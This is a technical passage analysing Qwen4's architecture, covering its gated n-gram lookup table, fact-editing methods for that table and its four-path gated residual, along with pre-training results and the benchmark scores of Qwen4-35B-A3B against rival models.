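Even without collisions, a lookup can be wrong for its context. York City is also an English football club, and the rows for this pair are the same in an article about the club as in one about New York. Gates address this problem. Qwen took them from Engram, a lookup module that Cheng, Tian and colleagues introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), a paper from DeepSeek and Peking University. Each of the model's four residual paths has its own gate. *Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026) gives the formula for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next:

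$$g_c = \sigma\!\left(\phi\!\left(\frac{\text{Norm}(W_c\, e)\cdot \text{Norm}(z_c)}{\sqrt{D}}\right)\right), \qquad \text{contribution to path } c = g_c\, W_v\, e$$

Here $e$ is the combined lookup vector, $z_c$ is the vector on path $c$ after the first layer, $D$ is that vector's length, and $W_c$ and $W_v$ are learned matrices. The fraction measures how well the lookup matches what the path already contains. The function $\phi$ takes the square root of the match's size and keeps its sign, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A match of 4 gives a gate of 0.88, and a match of −4 gives 0.12. The first layer has already mixed some of the earlier text into $z_c$, so the gate can depend on whether the article is about football.

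Each gate scales the whole lookup, so it can't remove one bad row and keep the other fifteen. Gates are probably most useful for rare sequences, because all of their rows may mainly reflect more frequent sequences. In that case the whole lookup is noise and is best ignored.

### Why the table doesn't need fast memory

The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the program can calculate all the addresses and start fetching rows before the model has computed anything. The program can't do this with experts, because a router needs the token's vector at its own layer to choose them. According to Kellogg, the server program vLLM fetches rows from ordinary memory while the graphics card computes the first layer, so much of the transfer is finished by the time the second layer needs the rows.

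The lookup happens at the second layer partly because this leaves time to fetch from the table. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that lookups at the first and second layers gave the same loss, but the second layer did slightly better on benchmarks. Splitting the same table between two layers brought no consistent benefit.

The lookups also read little data. At the 126.6 tokens per second that InsiderLLM measured on a home graphics card, they read about half a megabyte per second. A solid-state drive typically reads at least 4 KiB at a time, so each token's sixteen scattered rows may require sixteen separate reads, but that is still only about 8 megabytes per second. Processing a long prompt is more demanding because many tokens arrive at once. A full context window needs up to 4.3 GB of rows, though common phrases repeat and software can keep their rows in faster memory.

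Cheng and colleagues measured the slowdown with a much larger table. They added 100 billion parameters of n-gram vectors to two dense models and kept the whole table in the server's ordinary memory. Throughput fell by 1.9% for the model with 4 billion parameters and by 2.8% for the one with 8 billion. Their software fetched every row from ordinary memory, even the most common ones.

### Engram at equal size and computation

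Adding billions of parameters to a model usually improves it somewhat, whether they go into a table or into more experts. To test whether a table is the better use of parameters, Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same 262 billion tokens, each with 26.7 billion total parameters and 3.8 billion active. MoE-27B had 72 routed experts per layer and no table. Engram-27B had 55 routed experts per layer and put the saved parameters into a 5.7-billion-parameter table, used at layers 2 and 15. A third model, Engram-40B, kept the 55 experts and had a larger table.

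| | MoE-27B | Engram-27B | Engram-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the table | none | 5.7 billion | 18.5 billion |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

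Engram-27B beat MoE-27B on all 27 benchmarks in the comparison. Its gains were larger on reasoning (5.0 points on BBH) than on recalling facts (1.9 on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA), which is surprising for a method that adds a store of knowledge.

Cheng and colleagues explain this in terms of depth. They cite an earlier study of how a model without a table processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first layers, the vector for "Wales" represents the country. A few layers later it represents the title, and only at the sixth layer does it represent the person. A table can link the phrase to the person at the second layer, which leaves the later layers free for other work. Consistent with this, the vectors in Engram-27B's fifth layer were most similar to those in about the twelfth layer of MoE-27B.

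The table may also free attention from handling local phrases. After extra training on texts of 32,000 tokens, a version of Engram-27B with the same pre-training loss as MoE-27B scored 97.0% on a test of retrieving several hidden items, compared with 84.2% for MoE-27B. Qwen4 may gain less because its Gated DeltaNet layers include short convolutions that already combine neighbouring tokens, while both DeepSeek models used attention in every layer.

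To find the best split between experts and table, the researchers varied the table's share of a fixed number of parameters that are inactive for a given token. The loss was lowest with about 20% to 25% in the table. In models of about 10 billion parameters, the loss fell from 1.7248 without a table to 1.7109 near this optimum, and rose again when the table's share became too large. In Qwen4-35B-A3B, the table accounts for about 40% of the inactive parameters. This doesn't mean it is too large, because Qwen added the table without shrinking the 35-billion-parameter main model.

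When the Qwen team repeated the fixed-size comparison, it found a much smaller benefit. Putting a quarter of the parameters in the table lowered the loss from 1.202 to 1.197 but did not clearly improve benchmark scores. MMLU fell from 68.3 to 67.7 and its multilingual version from 58.3 to 56.2. The results may differ because of the length of training. The Qwen team used 300 training tokens per active parameter, while Cheng and colleagues used about 70, and longer training may give the experts time to learn what a table provides early in training.

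The main argument for Qwen4's table is therefore that storage is cheap. When the Qwen team added a table without removing any experts, the average score on nine benchmarks rose from 45.4 to 47.9, with almost no extra computation. Larger tables kept lowering the loss but didn't improve every benchmark score. As the table grew tenfold, the score on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, rose from 71.8 to 74.9, while the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 65.1 to 63.0.

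### Switching the lookup off

Kellogg connects the table to AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's idea of a "cognitive core", a small model that reasons well but leaves obscure facts to a separate store. Kellogg expects that this approach could one day let a model with only 2 billion parameters match Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus.

The main evidence for such a division is an experiment by DeepSeek. Cheng and colleagues suppressed the output of the lookup in a trained Engram model and reran the benchmarks without retraining. Kellogg worked out the drops in score from a chart in the paper.

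| Type of test | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Factual recall | 56–71% |
| Algorithmic reasoning, including mathematics | 33–64% |
| Code | 24–42% |
| Knowledge-intensive reasoning | 22–28% |
| Commonsense reasoning | 15–19% |
| Reading comprehension | 7–19% |

The top and bottom rows fit the idea well. Without the lookup, the model could still answer questions about a text in front of it, but it could no longer produce most facts from memory. The other rows fit less well, since the loss on MATH was 64%, about as large as the loss on factual recall. Kellogg suggests that the n-gram table may contain some procedural knowledge, such as when to use the formula for the slope of a line.

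A simpler explanation is that the rest of the model was trained with the lookup in place, so removing the lookup's vectors can disrupt processing in later layers that has nothing to do with stored facts. Cheng and colleagues make this point and therefore concentrate on the two extremes. A long calculation would be especially sensitive because one disrupted step can spoil the answer. Many reading tests, by contrast, are multiple-choice, so even a badly disrupted model would get some answers right by chance.

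The test also cannot show how much knowledge a model gains from having a table. If the tested model was Engram-27B, which the paper doesn't specify, its TriviaQA score fell from 50.7 to about 15. But MoE-27B, which never had a table, scored 48.8. Training evidently stores many facts in the table if the model has one, and in the experts otherwise. The experiment shows where one model stored its facts, but not whether a small core can reason as well as a large model when the facts are stored elsewhere.

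These results come from a DeepSeek research model that had two lookup layers and had only been pre-trained. In Qwen4-35B-A3B, the table is a larger share of the main model and table together (37%, compared with 21% in Engram-27B), but the model uses it at only one layer. Its losses could therefore be higher or lower than those in the DeepSeek model.

A table of this kind can supply only the rows for n-grams that appear in the input. The question "In which city is the Empire State Building?" retrieves the rows for "Empire State" and "State Building", but not those for "New York City", so the table helps only if the rows it retrieves contain the association with New York. Many facts depend on more than three neighbouring tokens, and the main model has to put these together itself.

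### Changing facts in the table

If much of a model's factual knowledge is in a table, it should be possible to correct a fact by changing a few rows. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three obstacles. Rewording a question leads to different rows, which the edit may not have changed. Two edits may need opposite changes to the same row. Common rows also serve many unrelated texts.

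Suppose that Alex has moved from Lab M to Lab N. EngramEdit first has the model write several versions of the request for Alex's employer. It then searches for a change to the lookup's output at "Alex" that makes the model answer "Lab N" to all of them. Finally, it works out how to change the rows so that they produce this output, for all the edits in a batch at once:

$$\min_{u}\; \sum_p \Big\lVert \sum_{j \in G_p} u_j - b_p \Big\rVert^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \lVert u_j \rVert^2$$

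$G_p$ is the set of n-grams that wording $p$ looks up, $u_j$ is the change to the vector of n-gram $j$, and $b_p$ is the change in output that the wording needs. The penalty $\lambda_j$ is higher for short or frequent n-grams, so most of the edit goes to the n-grams that affect the fewest other texts. If each vector is a single number, the needed change is 1, and the penalties are 0.4 for "of Alex" and 0.1 for "employer of Alex", the best solution changes "of Alex" by 0.19 and "employer of Alex" by 0.74.

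The researchers made 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts for testing editing methods. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| | Edited question | New wordings | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| Training the subject's rows directly | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| MoEEdit, which changes experts | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

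All three methods made the model repeat the new fact when asked in the original words. Editing the table clearly protected unrelated facts better, and the extra wordings and joint calculation made the edits work for new questions. About 2% of the new wordings reached none of the rows that EngramEdit had changed for the fact, and these accounted for half of its failures on new wordings. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six tests of general ability.

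Cai and colleagues also tested whether the model can reason with a new fact, for example by working out which city Alex's employer is based in. When the model had to answer at once, EngramEdit did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. When the model could reason in writing, EngramEdit was nearly three times as accurate as the next best method. The likely reason is that once the model writes the name of an intermediate person or place, it looks up the rows for that name, including any edits there.

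The edited model was LongCat-Flash-Lite, which combines the n-gram vectors directly with each token's input vector, according to vLLM's *longcat flash ngram*. In Qwen4, the lookup comes later and the retrieved vectors pass through gates, which might suppress an edited vector that no longer matches its context. Cai and colleagues derive a version of the method for gated tables but don't test it on a Qwen model.

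### Teaching the table new tasks

Wu ran a harder test on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose table works the same way as Qwen4's. The model had to learn word inflection in seven languages, one after another, including Northern Sami, Navajo and Amharic. Wu compared training only the table with two uses of LoRA, a common method that learns small additions to the main model's weights. One kept training the same additions throughout, and the other merged them into the model after each language and started new ones.

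| | Table only | One continuing LoRA | New LoRA per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct inflections at the end | 56.9% | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved (71 of 128 before) | 68 | 32 | 94 |
| Programming problems solved (51 of 64 before) | 55 | 52 | 55 |

Training the table worked poorly for the hardest languages. Right after training on Northern Sami, the model inflected 13 of 64 test words correctly, compared with 31 or 32 with LoRA. Inflection is an unfavourable test for a lookup table because the rules have to work for new words, and many of those words' n-grams lead to rows that the training didn't change. The table training also changed far fewer numbers, between 8 and 24 million for each language, while a set of LoRA additions had 2.79 billion.

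Wu nevertheless recommends putting new knowledge only into the table, because this disturbed the main model's internal vectors least. On general mathematics problems, the vectors changed by 26% over the seven languages, nearly all of it with the first language. The two LoRA methods changed them by 64% and 97%. Kellogg likewise concludes that the table preserved more of the model's existing ability in mathematics and code. The results support this against the continuing LoRA, but not against the merged one. The model failed ten previously solved problems after the table updates, but only seven after merged LoRA, which also solved many new ones. Much of the change in mathematics scores came from whether the scoring program could read the final answer, so they measure ability only roughly. Wu also ran the experiment only once, with one order of languages.

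Learning new languages also caused forgetting in the table. The seven languages together changed just 0.21% of the rows, but each language shared thousands of rows with earlier ones, including those for the fixed wording of the exercises. Later training overwrote these shared rows, and accuracy on the first six languages fell by an average of 7.3 percentage points.

In *Delta N-gram*, Wu therefore leaves the original table untouched and stores all changes in a separate patch, which the software adds to the rows when it reads them. A small network, trained beforehand, reads new text and writes the patch. In a prototype with 0.6 billion parameters, 16 of 16 facts survived a second round of writing, compared with two to four when Wu trained the table directly. But when Wu rephrased the questions, the model did no better than with an empty patch. On Flash-Next, the patch made almost no difference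 to languages learned earlier, where correct inflections fell by 12 out of 448. But it taught the model very little, and the model could reproduce only about a quarter of the examples written into the patch. Eight rows for formatting tokens, which every example used, caused over 98% of the disturbance at the second layer on mathematics problems.

### Whether facts can be updated like database entries

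Kellogg imagines a company that moves its returns to Dock 3. The company would train a small patch, test it, give it a version number and remove it if something went wrong. Two teams could share one main model while using different versions of the table.

Such patches are practical to manage. The changed rows are known exactly, so software can restore the old values or keep the changes separate from the start. The patches are also small. The rows Wu changed for one language would take up 16 to 48 MB at 16-bit precision.

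A database, however, has one entry for the dock, and every program that looks it up gets the same answer. The n-gram table has no single entry for a fact, so "Where do returns go?" and "Where should I take a parcel that a customer sent back?" lead to different rows, and an edit has to cover both. EngramEdit does this well, but its edits still failed for 3% of new wordings on CounterFact, and accuracy on unrelated facts fell by 1.6 percentage points. Each further patch may change rows that earlier ones rely on. Kellogg also wonders whether the thousandth patch would still be easy to install.

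Editing the table also doesn't reliably delete the old fact. DeepSeek's model kept 29% of its TriviaQA score with the lookup switched off, so the main model also stores some facts, which edits to the table don't change. A company that has to remove someone's personal data from a model couldn't rely on editing the table.

It is simpler to keep a dock number in a database and have software add it to the prompt. The model can then read it from the prompt, an ability that declined least when DeepSeek switched the lookup off. Editing the table makes more sense for large numbers of stable facts that would take up too much space in every prompt, if an occasional wrong answer is acceptable.

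## The gated residual and the evidence from pre-training

Attention, Gated DeltaNet and the experts all add their output to the residual path. Qwen4 has four such paths with learned gates, which are meant to give late layers better access to what early layers computed and to keep training stable.

### What limits a single path

Each layer rescales the sum before reading it, so every vector added to a single path reduces the share of the earlier ones. Suppose 31 parts of a model have each added a vector of length 1, all at right angles to one another. The sum has a length of √31, or about 5.6, so the first vector is only 18% as long as the sum. The first layer could write a longer vector, but that would make the vector more prominent for every later layer, including those that don't need it.

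A second path that later layers hardly write to would solve this. If the other 30 vectors are added to that path at a tenth of their length, the first vector makes up 88% of the total.

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* describes a crude version of this idea in a 25-billion-parameter model with four paths. Each part of the model reads a fixed weighted sum of the paths and writes to one of them in turn. Even this version lowered the loss by about 0.01 with almost no extra computation.

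### How the gates read and write

The exact formulas come from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose released configuration and code are the basis for the description by Raschka, in *gated residuals*. All four paths start as copies of the token's vocabulary entry. Each layer then reads and writes twice, once for attention or Gated DeltaNet and once for the experts:

$$x = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} g_i \odot \hat{R}_i, \qquad R_i' = R_i + s_i\, y$$

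- $R_i$ is the vector on path $i$, and $\hat{R}_i$ is the same vector after rescaling.
- $g_i$ is the read gate, a list with one number between 0 and 1 for each number on the path. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry.
- $x$ is the input to attention, Gated DeltaNet or the experts, and $y$ is their output.
- $s_i$ is the write gate, a single number between 0 and 2 for each path. A value of 1 gives ordinary addition.

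The gates depend on all four paths. If $\hat{R}$ is the four rescaled vectors joined into one, then:

$$g = \sigma\!\left(W_u\, \text{SiLU}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{4} W_d \hat{R}\right)\right), \qquad s = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{1}{4} W_w \hat{R}\right)$$

The $W$ matrices are learned, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the n-gram table's gates. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into values close to zero.

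In an invented example with two paths of two numbers each, path 1 holds (7, 1) and path 2 holds (2, −2). Their root mean squares are 5 and 2, so dividing each vector by its own rescales them to (1.4, 0.2) and (1, −1). Multiplying these by read gates of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) gives (0.7, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1), which average to (0.8, 0). Suppose the experts turn this input into (1, 2). This output is multiplied by a write gate of 0.1 for path 1 and 1.5 for path 2, then added to what each path originally held, giving (7.1, 1.2) and (3.5, 1). Path 1 is almost unchanged, while path 2 has changed a great deal.

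In Flash-Next, $W_d$ reduces the 10,240 numbers on the four paths to 320, and $W_u$ expands them again into 10,240 gates. If Qwen4-35B-A3B keeps these proportions, the matrices for each read and write have about 4.2 million parameters, or 0.34 billion over 40 layers. That is 1% of the main model's total parameters but roughly a tenth of its active parameters.

### Hyper-Connections and DeepSeek's constraint

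The idea of several residual paths is older than Qwen4. Zhu and colleagues introduced Hyper-Connections in 2024, and DeepSeek modified them in *mHC* (2025), short for manifold-constrained Hyper-Connections. Both designs read a weighted sum of the paths and write back with one weight per path, but they also mix the paths with one another at every step:

$$R_i' = \sum_j M_{ij} R_j + s_i\, y$$

The original design puts no limits on the mixing matrix $M$. According to *mHC-SSM* (2026), DeepSeek's objection is that the matrices of successive layers multiply, so the signal can grow or shrink without bound. A 40-layer model mixes the signal 80 times. A 5% increase at each mixing would make the signal about 50 times as large, and a 5% decrease would leave less than 2% of it.

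DeepSeek's remedy is to make $M$ doubly stochastic, meaning that it has no negative entries and every row and column adds up to one. For two paths, such a matrix might keep 80% of each path and exchange 20%. Paths holding 10 and 0 then become 8 and 2, and the total stays at 10. *mHC-lite* (2026) explains that this works at any depth because the product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so repeated mixing can't amplify the signal. To get such a matrix, the software rescales the rows and columns in turn, 20 times. DeepSeek considered the method mature enough for its *DeepSeek-V4* models.

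A possible drawback is that mixing blurs the differences between paths. Applying the example's matrix ten times would leave the paths holding about 5.03 and 4.97. A model can learn to mix less, but Qwen's design avoids the problem by leaving out $M$, so each path accumulates what the layers write to it.

In its August report on Flash-Next, the Qwen team places the gated residual in the same family as both earlier designs, cites them, and presents its formulas as a variation on theirs. The team credits the gate to its own earlier work on GatedNorm, which adds a gate after the rescaling step in an ordinary transformer. Alibaba's November post on Qwen4-Max cites neither Hyper-Connections nor DeepSeek's version and gives no formulas, as 박정환 notes in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*.

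### Tests of the residual designs

The Qwen team compared the designs in models with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, trained on 560 billion tokens. In the static version of DeepSeek's design, the weights for reading, writing and mixing are the same for every token, while in the dynamic version they depend on what the paths contain.

| | Loss | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
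| One ordinary path | 1.617 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek's design, static | 1.596 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek's design, dynamic | 1.594 | 54.5 |
| Gated residual | 1.590 | 54.7 |

Most of the improvement in loss comes from simply having four paths. The static version achieves 0.021 of the total reduction of 0.027, yet it adds only 24 learned numbers per read and write, going by the count in *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026). The gated residual's extra parameters therefore can't be the main reason for its lower loss. On benchmarks, however, more than half of the gain appears only when the weights depend on the token.

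The gated residual and the dynamic version of DeepSeek's design score almost the same on benchmarks. Qwen prefers its own for efficiency and stability. Without $M$, the processor reads the four paths one fewer time at each step, and no constraint is needed to keep the signal in bounds.

In a separate comparison, a design called Attention Residual, combined with GatedNorm, reached a lower loss than the gated residual (1.758 versus 1.762). But in that design, each part attends to the separate outputs of all earlier parts, up to 55 in the test model, instead of reading four sums as in the gated residual.

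To find out what the extra paths do, the team measured how much each earlier layer contributed to the input of later layers. In a 20-layer model, the first layer's Gated DeltaNet supplied 13.8% of the input to attention in the sixteenth layer, compared with 2.0% in an otherwise identical model with one path. An equal split among all earlier parts would give each about 3%. In all five trained models the team examined, exactly one path carried information over long distances, typically about 11 layers, while the other three carried it to nearby layers.

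The labels in Kellogg's drawing of the paths, such as "place name" and "phrase grammar", are illustrative. The team's analysis supports a division by distance rather than by subject. Nobody assigns roles to the paths in Qwen4, whereas *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) describes an attempt to create specialized paths by training each for a different objective.

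The main overhead comes from moving four vectors in and out of memory instead of one. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) measured this overhead during training of Flash-Next, which has 96 pairs of reads and writes. For 131,000 tokens, one pair took 34.7 milliseconds on an NVIDIA B200 processor with standard optimization and 17.8 milliseconds with specially written code. The Qwen team found that, when running the model, it could store the paths at 8 bits per number, half the usual space, with almost no loss of quality.

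### What Alibaba reports about Qwen4-Max

Alibaba has published two main results from pre-training its flagship. The first is that the run had no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss that can force a team to go back to an earlier copy of the model. According to 박정환, the published curve falls from about 1.8 to 1.04. Its horizontal axis shows only the percentage of training completed, so readers can't tell how many tokens Alibaba used.

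The second result is a comparison in bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts a text:

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $B$ is the length of the text in bytes, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token. If a model gives "late" a probability of 0.2, the token contributes $-\log_2 0.2$, or 2.32 bits. With the space before it, the word takes up five bytes, so the result is 0.46 bits per byte. Lower is better. Models that divide text into tokens differently are easier to compare by bits per byte than by the ordinary loss, which is an average per token.

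Alibaba tested Qwen4-Max before post-training on texts in four areas: knowledge, code, question answering, and science and mathematics. It had between about 5% and 13% fewer bits per byte than Qwen3.8-Max in all four, with a quarter fewer active parameters. On knowledge, the figure fell from 0.560 to 0.486 bits per byte (Alibaba multiplies its results by ten, so it reports 5.60 and 4.86). If tokens average four bytes, the typical probability the model gives the true token would rise from about 21% to 26%.

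Qwen4-Max also did better than GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and Kimi-K3.1-Pro. However, only the DeepSeek model has "Base" in its name. If Alibaba used post-trained versions of the other two, the comparison favours Qwen4-Max, because post-training often makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

### How much credit the architecture deserves

The comparison with Qwen3.8-Max can't isolate the effect of any one part. Alibaba introduced sparse attention, the gated residual and an n-gram table of 328 billion parameters in the same model, and it may also have changed the training data. The tests are internal, and a training set with more text resembling the test material would also lower the results.

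The best-controlled evidence comes from Flash-Next. The Qwen team compared the first 276 billion tokens of three training runs that used the same data order, learning-rate schedule and optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights). Adding the gated residual to the older Qwen3.5 design lowered the loss by 0.026. Adding the n-gram table and a refinement of the gated residual lowered it by another 0.032.

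The total drop of 0.058 is less than 4% of a loss of about 1.6, the level in the team's smaller models. For the same text and tokens, bits per byte falls by the same percentage as loss. If the gain were similar in Qwen4-Max, these two changes would not fully explain even the smallest of the four improvements, and would explain only about a quarter of the one on knowledge. This is a rough estimate, since the gain could change later in training and the table may help more with knowledge than with average text. Still, much of the improvement probably comes from data, longer training or better training settings.

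The Qwen team raised a 156-billion-parameter model's average on seven benchmarks from 56.4 to 60.6 by changing only the learning rate and batch size used to train it. Some of this gain may come from the architecture, because a more stable model tolerates a higher learning rate.

The evidence on stability is stronger. At three times the best learning rate, adding GatedNorm alone cut the number of loss spikes from 32 to 3.2 per 10,000 training steps. This test isolates the effect of the gate, but not that of the four paths. A new optimizer, Muon, also reduced spikes. At twice the best learning rate, the old design had 4.3 spikes per 10,000 steps with the previous optimizer and 0.2 with Muon, and adding the gated residual made no further difference. Its benefit appeared at four times the best rate, where the run with Muon and the gated residual had no spikes. The smooth training of Qwen4-Max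 fits these results, but Alibaba has no matching run without the gates to show that they were necessary.

The small test models are a better guide to Qwen4-35B-A3B than Qwen4-Max, which has about 70 times as many main parameters. The test models have nearly the same number of active parameters as the open model, and the gated residual raised their benchmark average by 3.8 points. That gain was measured before post-training, and such gains don't always last. When the Qwen team tried to reduce memory traffic by letting each part read only the two paths with the highest gates, pre-training loss and benchmarks hardly changed, but the model became clearly worse after post-training.

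## How well it codes, works as an agent and reads images

Alibaba tested the post-trained model on 12 benchmarks that cover coding, office work, medicine, science, charts and video. It compared the model with the dense Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab had released on November 21. Inkling 2 Mini is the closest rival in design. It has 26 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token, according to Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026).

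### The twelve tests

Qwen4-35B-A3B beat Inkling 2 Mini on 11 of the 12 tests and tied on the other, 智东西 reports. It beat Qwen3.8-27B on ten. Against Flash-Next, it led on six and trailed on the other six. The table gives the scores, or just which model did better where reports on the release give only the order.

| Test | Subject | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 61.8 | 58.7 |
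| NL2Repo | Building a code repository | 51.7 | lower |
| HealthBench Professional | Medical reasoning | 47.4 | 34.8 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automating office software | higher | lower |
| VideoIndex | Understanding video | higher | lower |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Work on a command line | 21.2 | higher |
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | Software engineering | 16.1 | 27.1 |
| APEX Agents v1.1 | Professional agent work | lower | higher |
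| GPQA | Difficult science questions | lower | higher |

Three of the coding tests differ in how much the model has to do by itself. In NL2Repo, it builds an entire repository from a description in ordinary language. In FrontierCode, it changes the code of existing open-source projects. Automatic tests and a second AI model with a list of criteria assess the changes, and failing any "blocking" check reduces the task's score to zero. In Terminal-Bench, the model works on a command line, and automatic tests check whether it has completed the task, with no partial credit.

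AutomationBench-AA has 657 tasks in which the model operates online business software through programming interfaces (APIs). A typical task might be to find an unpaid invoice in one system, look up the customer in another and send a reminder. A model that breaks one of a task's safety rules gets no credit, even if it finishes the task. These details come from *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company whose versions of several benchmarks appear in Alibaba's table.

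HealthBench Professional is one of OpenAI's HealthBench tests. The original HealthBench grades answers to health questions against criteria that doctors wrote, so an answer can lose points for leaving out a warning or getting a fact wrong.

### Whether it matches Flash-Next

Hugging Face's launch post, as quoted by らぼまる, calls the model "comparable to the much larger" Flash-Next, "or even better in some tasks". Its six wins and six losses against Flash-Next seem to support this, but that count doesn't show how large the margins were.

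The 3.1-point lead on DeepSWE would be about three tasks on a 100-task test, and a second run could easily reverse it. The lead on HealthBench Professional is much larger, at 12.6 points. Flash-Next has a similar architecture and over three times as many main parameters, so the smaller model's advantage in medicine most likely comes from better training.

Qwen4-35B-A3B trails Flash-Next by the most on FrontierCode, where the gap is 11 points. Artificial Analysis's version of the test has 132 tasks, so the gap is about 15 tasks, too many to confidently attribute to chance. Flash-Next also leads on Terminal-Bench and APEX Agents. The two models are comparable overall on Alibaba's selection of tests, but someone who wants an agent for hard programming work would do better with Flash-Next, if they have enough memory to run it.

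智东西 also praises the model's understanding of charts. If the chart test is the sixth of the twelve on which the model beat Flash-Next, then it must have lost on AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 long office tasks that require finished files. That loss would be notable, because Alibaba says it trained the Qwen4 models especially for such work.

Developers' own tables can also be a poor guide to practical work. Botmonster Tech notes that Inkling 2 Mini beat Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks but ranked below it in the first independent test of real coding work, where it read the code but edited no files. A lead of 11 to nil over Inkling 2 Mini is good evidence that Qwen4-35B-A3B is better on benchmarks, but somewhat weaker evidence that it will finish more of a programmer's tasks.

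### Why one coding score is three times another

Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 61.8 on DeepSWE and 21.2 on Terminal-Bench. The scores depend on how difficult the tasks are as well as on the model's ability, so it isn't necessarily three times as good at software engineering as at using a command line.

Older results suggest that the difficulty accounts for most of the gap. In August, Ornith (2026), a developer of open models, published scores on both tests for several larger models, using Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version than the one Alibaba used.

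| | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ornith-1.5-397B | 56.0 | 86.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 54.4 | 82.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.2 | 82.7 |

All four models scored 26 to 37 points higher on Terminal-Bench than on DeepSWE, whereas Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 41 points lower. Even a small Ornith model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, scored 68.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Alibaba's newer model of the same size is unlikely to be three times worse at such work, so version 4.1 must be much harder.

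Qwen4-35B-A3B beat the larger Flash-Next on DeepSWE but lost to it on Terminal-Bench. Both models faced the same tasks, so difficulty can't explain this difference, and command-line work does seem to be a relative weakness. This may be because such tasks require knowledge of many programs and their settings, which a larger model has more room to store.

The DeepSWE score is also surprisingly high, above the 59.0 that Ornith listed for Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model in general. The test versions may differ, and so may the software that gives each model its tools, which can change a score considerably. Training may also explain the result. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can check, such as making a set of tests pass, and a model that has practised on many of them may do well on a similar benchmark without being equally good at less familiar work. The model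 scored 16.1 on Artificial Analysis's FrontierCode, whose tasks are private and therefore harder for developers to prepare for. None of this shows that Alibaba trained on DeepSWE's own tasks.

A score of 21.2% means the model fails nearly four out of five of the new Terminal-Bench tasks. Artificial Analysis's slightly older version 4.0 has 66 tasks. If version 4.1 has as many, the model completed 14 of them. With so few tasks, luck in which ones were chosen would alone typically move the score by about five points.

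### The Artificial Analysis index

Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 24.7 at the highest reasoning effort on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, against 28.5 for Flash-Next, as 박정환 reports. This is the most useful single figure because Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, under the same conditions for every model.

Version 5.0 of the index combines nine tests in four categories, each of which counts for a quarter.

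| Category | Tests and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (15%), AutomationBench-AA (5%), GDP.pdf (5%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%), CritPt hard subset (10%) |
| General | AA-Omniscience (15%), HLE-Diamond (10%) |

GDP.pdf consists of questions about long documents. In Terminal-Bench-Science, the model does scientific work on a command line, and CritPt contains research problems in physics. HLE-Diamond is a selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test. The index is the weighted average of the nine results:

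$$\text{index} = \sum_i w_i\, s_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of test $i$ and $s_i$ is the model's score on it. Most scores are the percentage of tasks the model gets right. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis instead compares two models' work at a time and calculates an Elo rating from the outcomes, as in chess. It has to convert this rating before averaging.

This formula and Alibaba's figures help explain the gap to Flash-Next. If the index uses the FrontierCode scores in Alibaba's table, the smaller model's 11-point deficit on that test lowers its index by 0.15 × 11, or 1.65 points. That would be over two fifths of the 3.8-point gap.

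The index favours agents, since tests in which the model can use tools make up 70% of the weight. Tests with private tasks make up 60%, which limits how much developers can gain by training for them. AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions, contributes 10% of the weight for accuracy and 5% for avoiding made-up answers. A model that declined to answer all 3,000 questions would still get the full 5 points for avoiding made-up answers, so a small part of any score may reflect caution more than ability.

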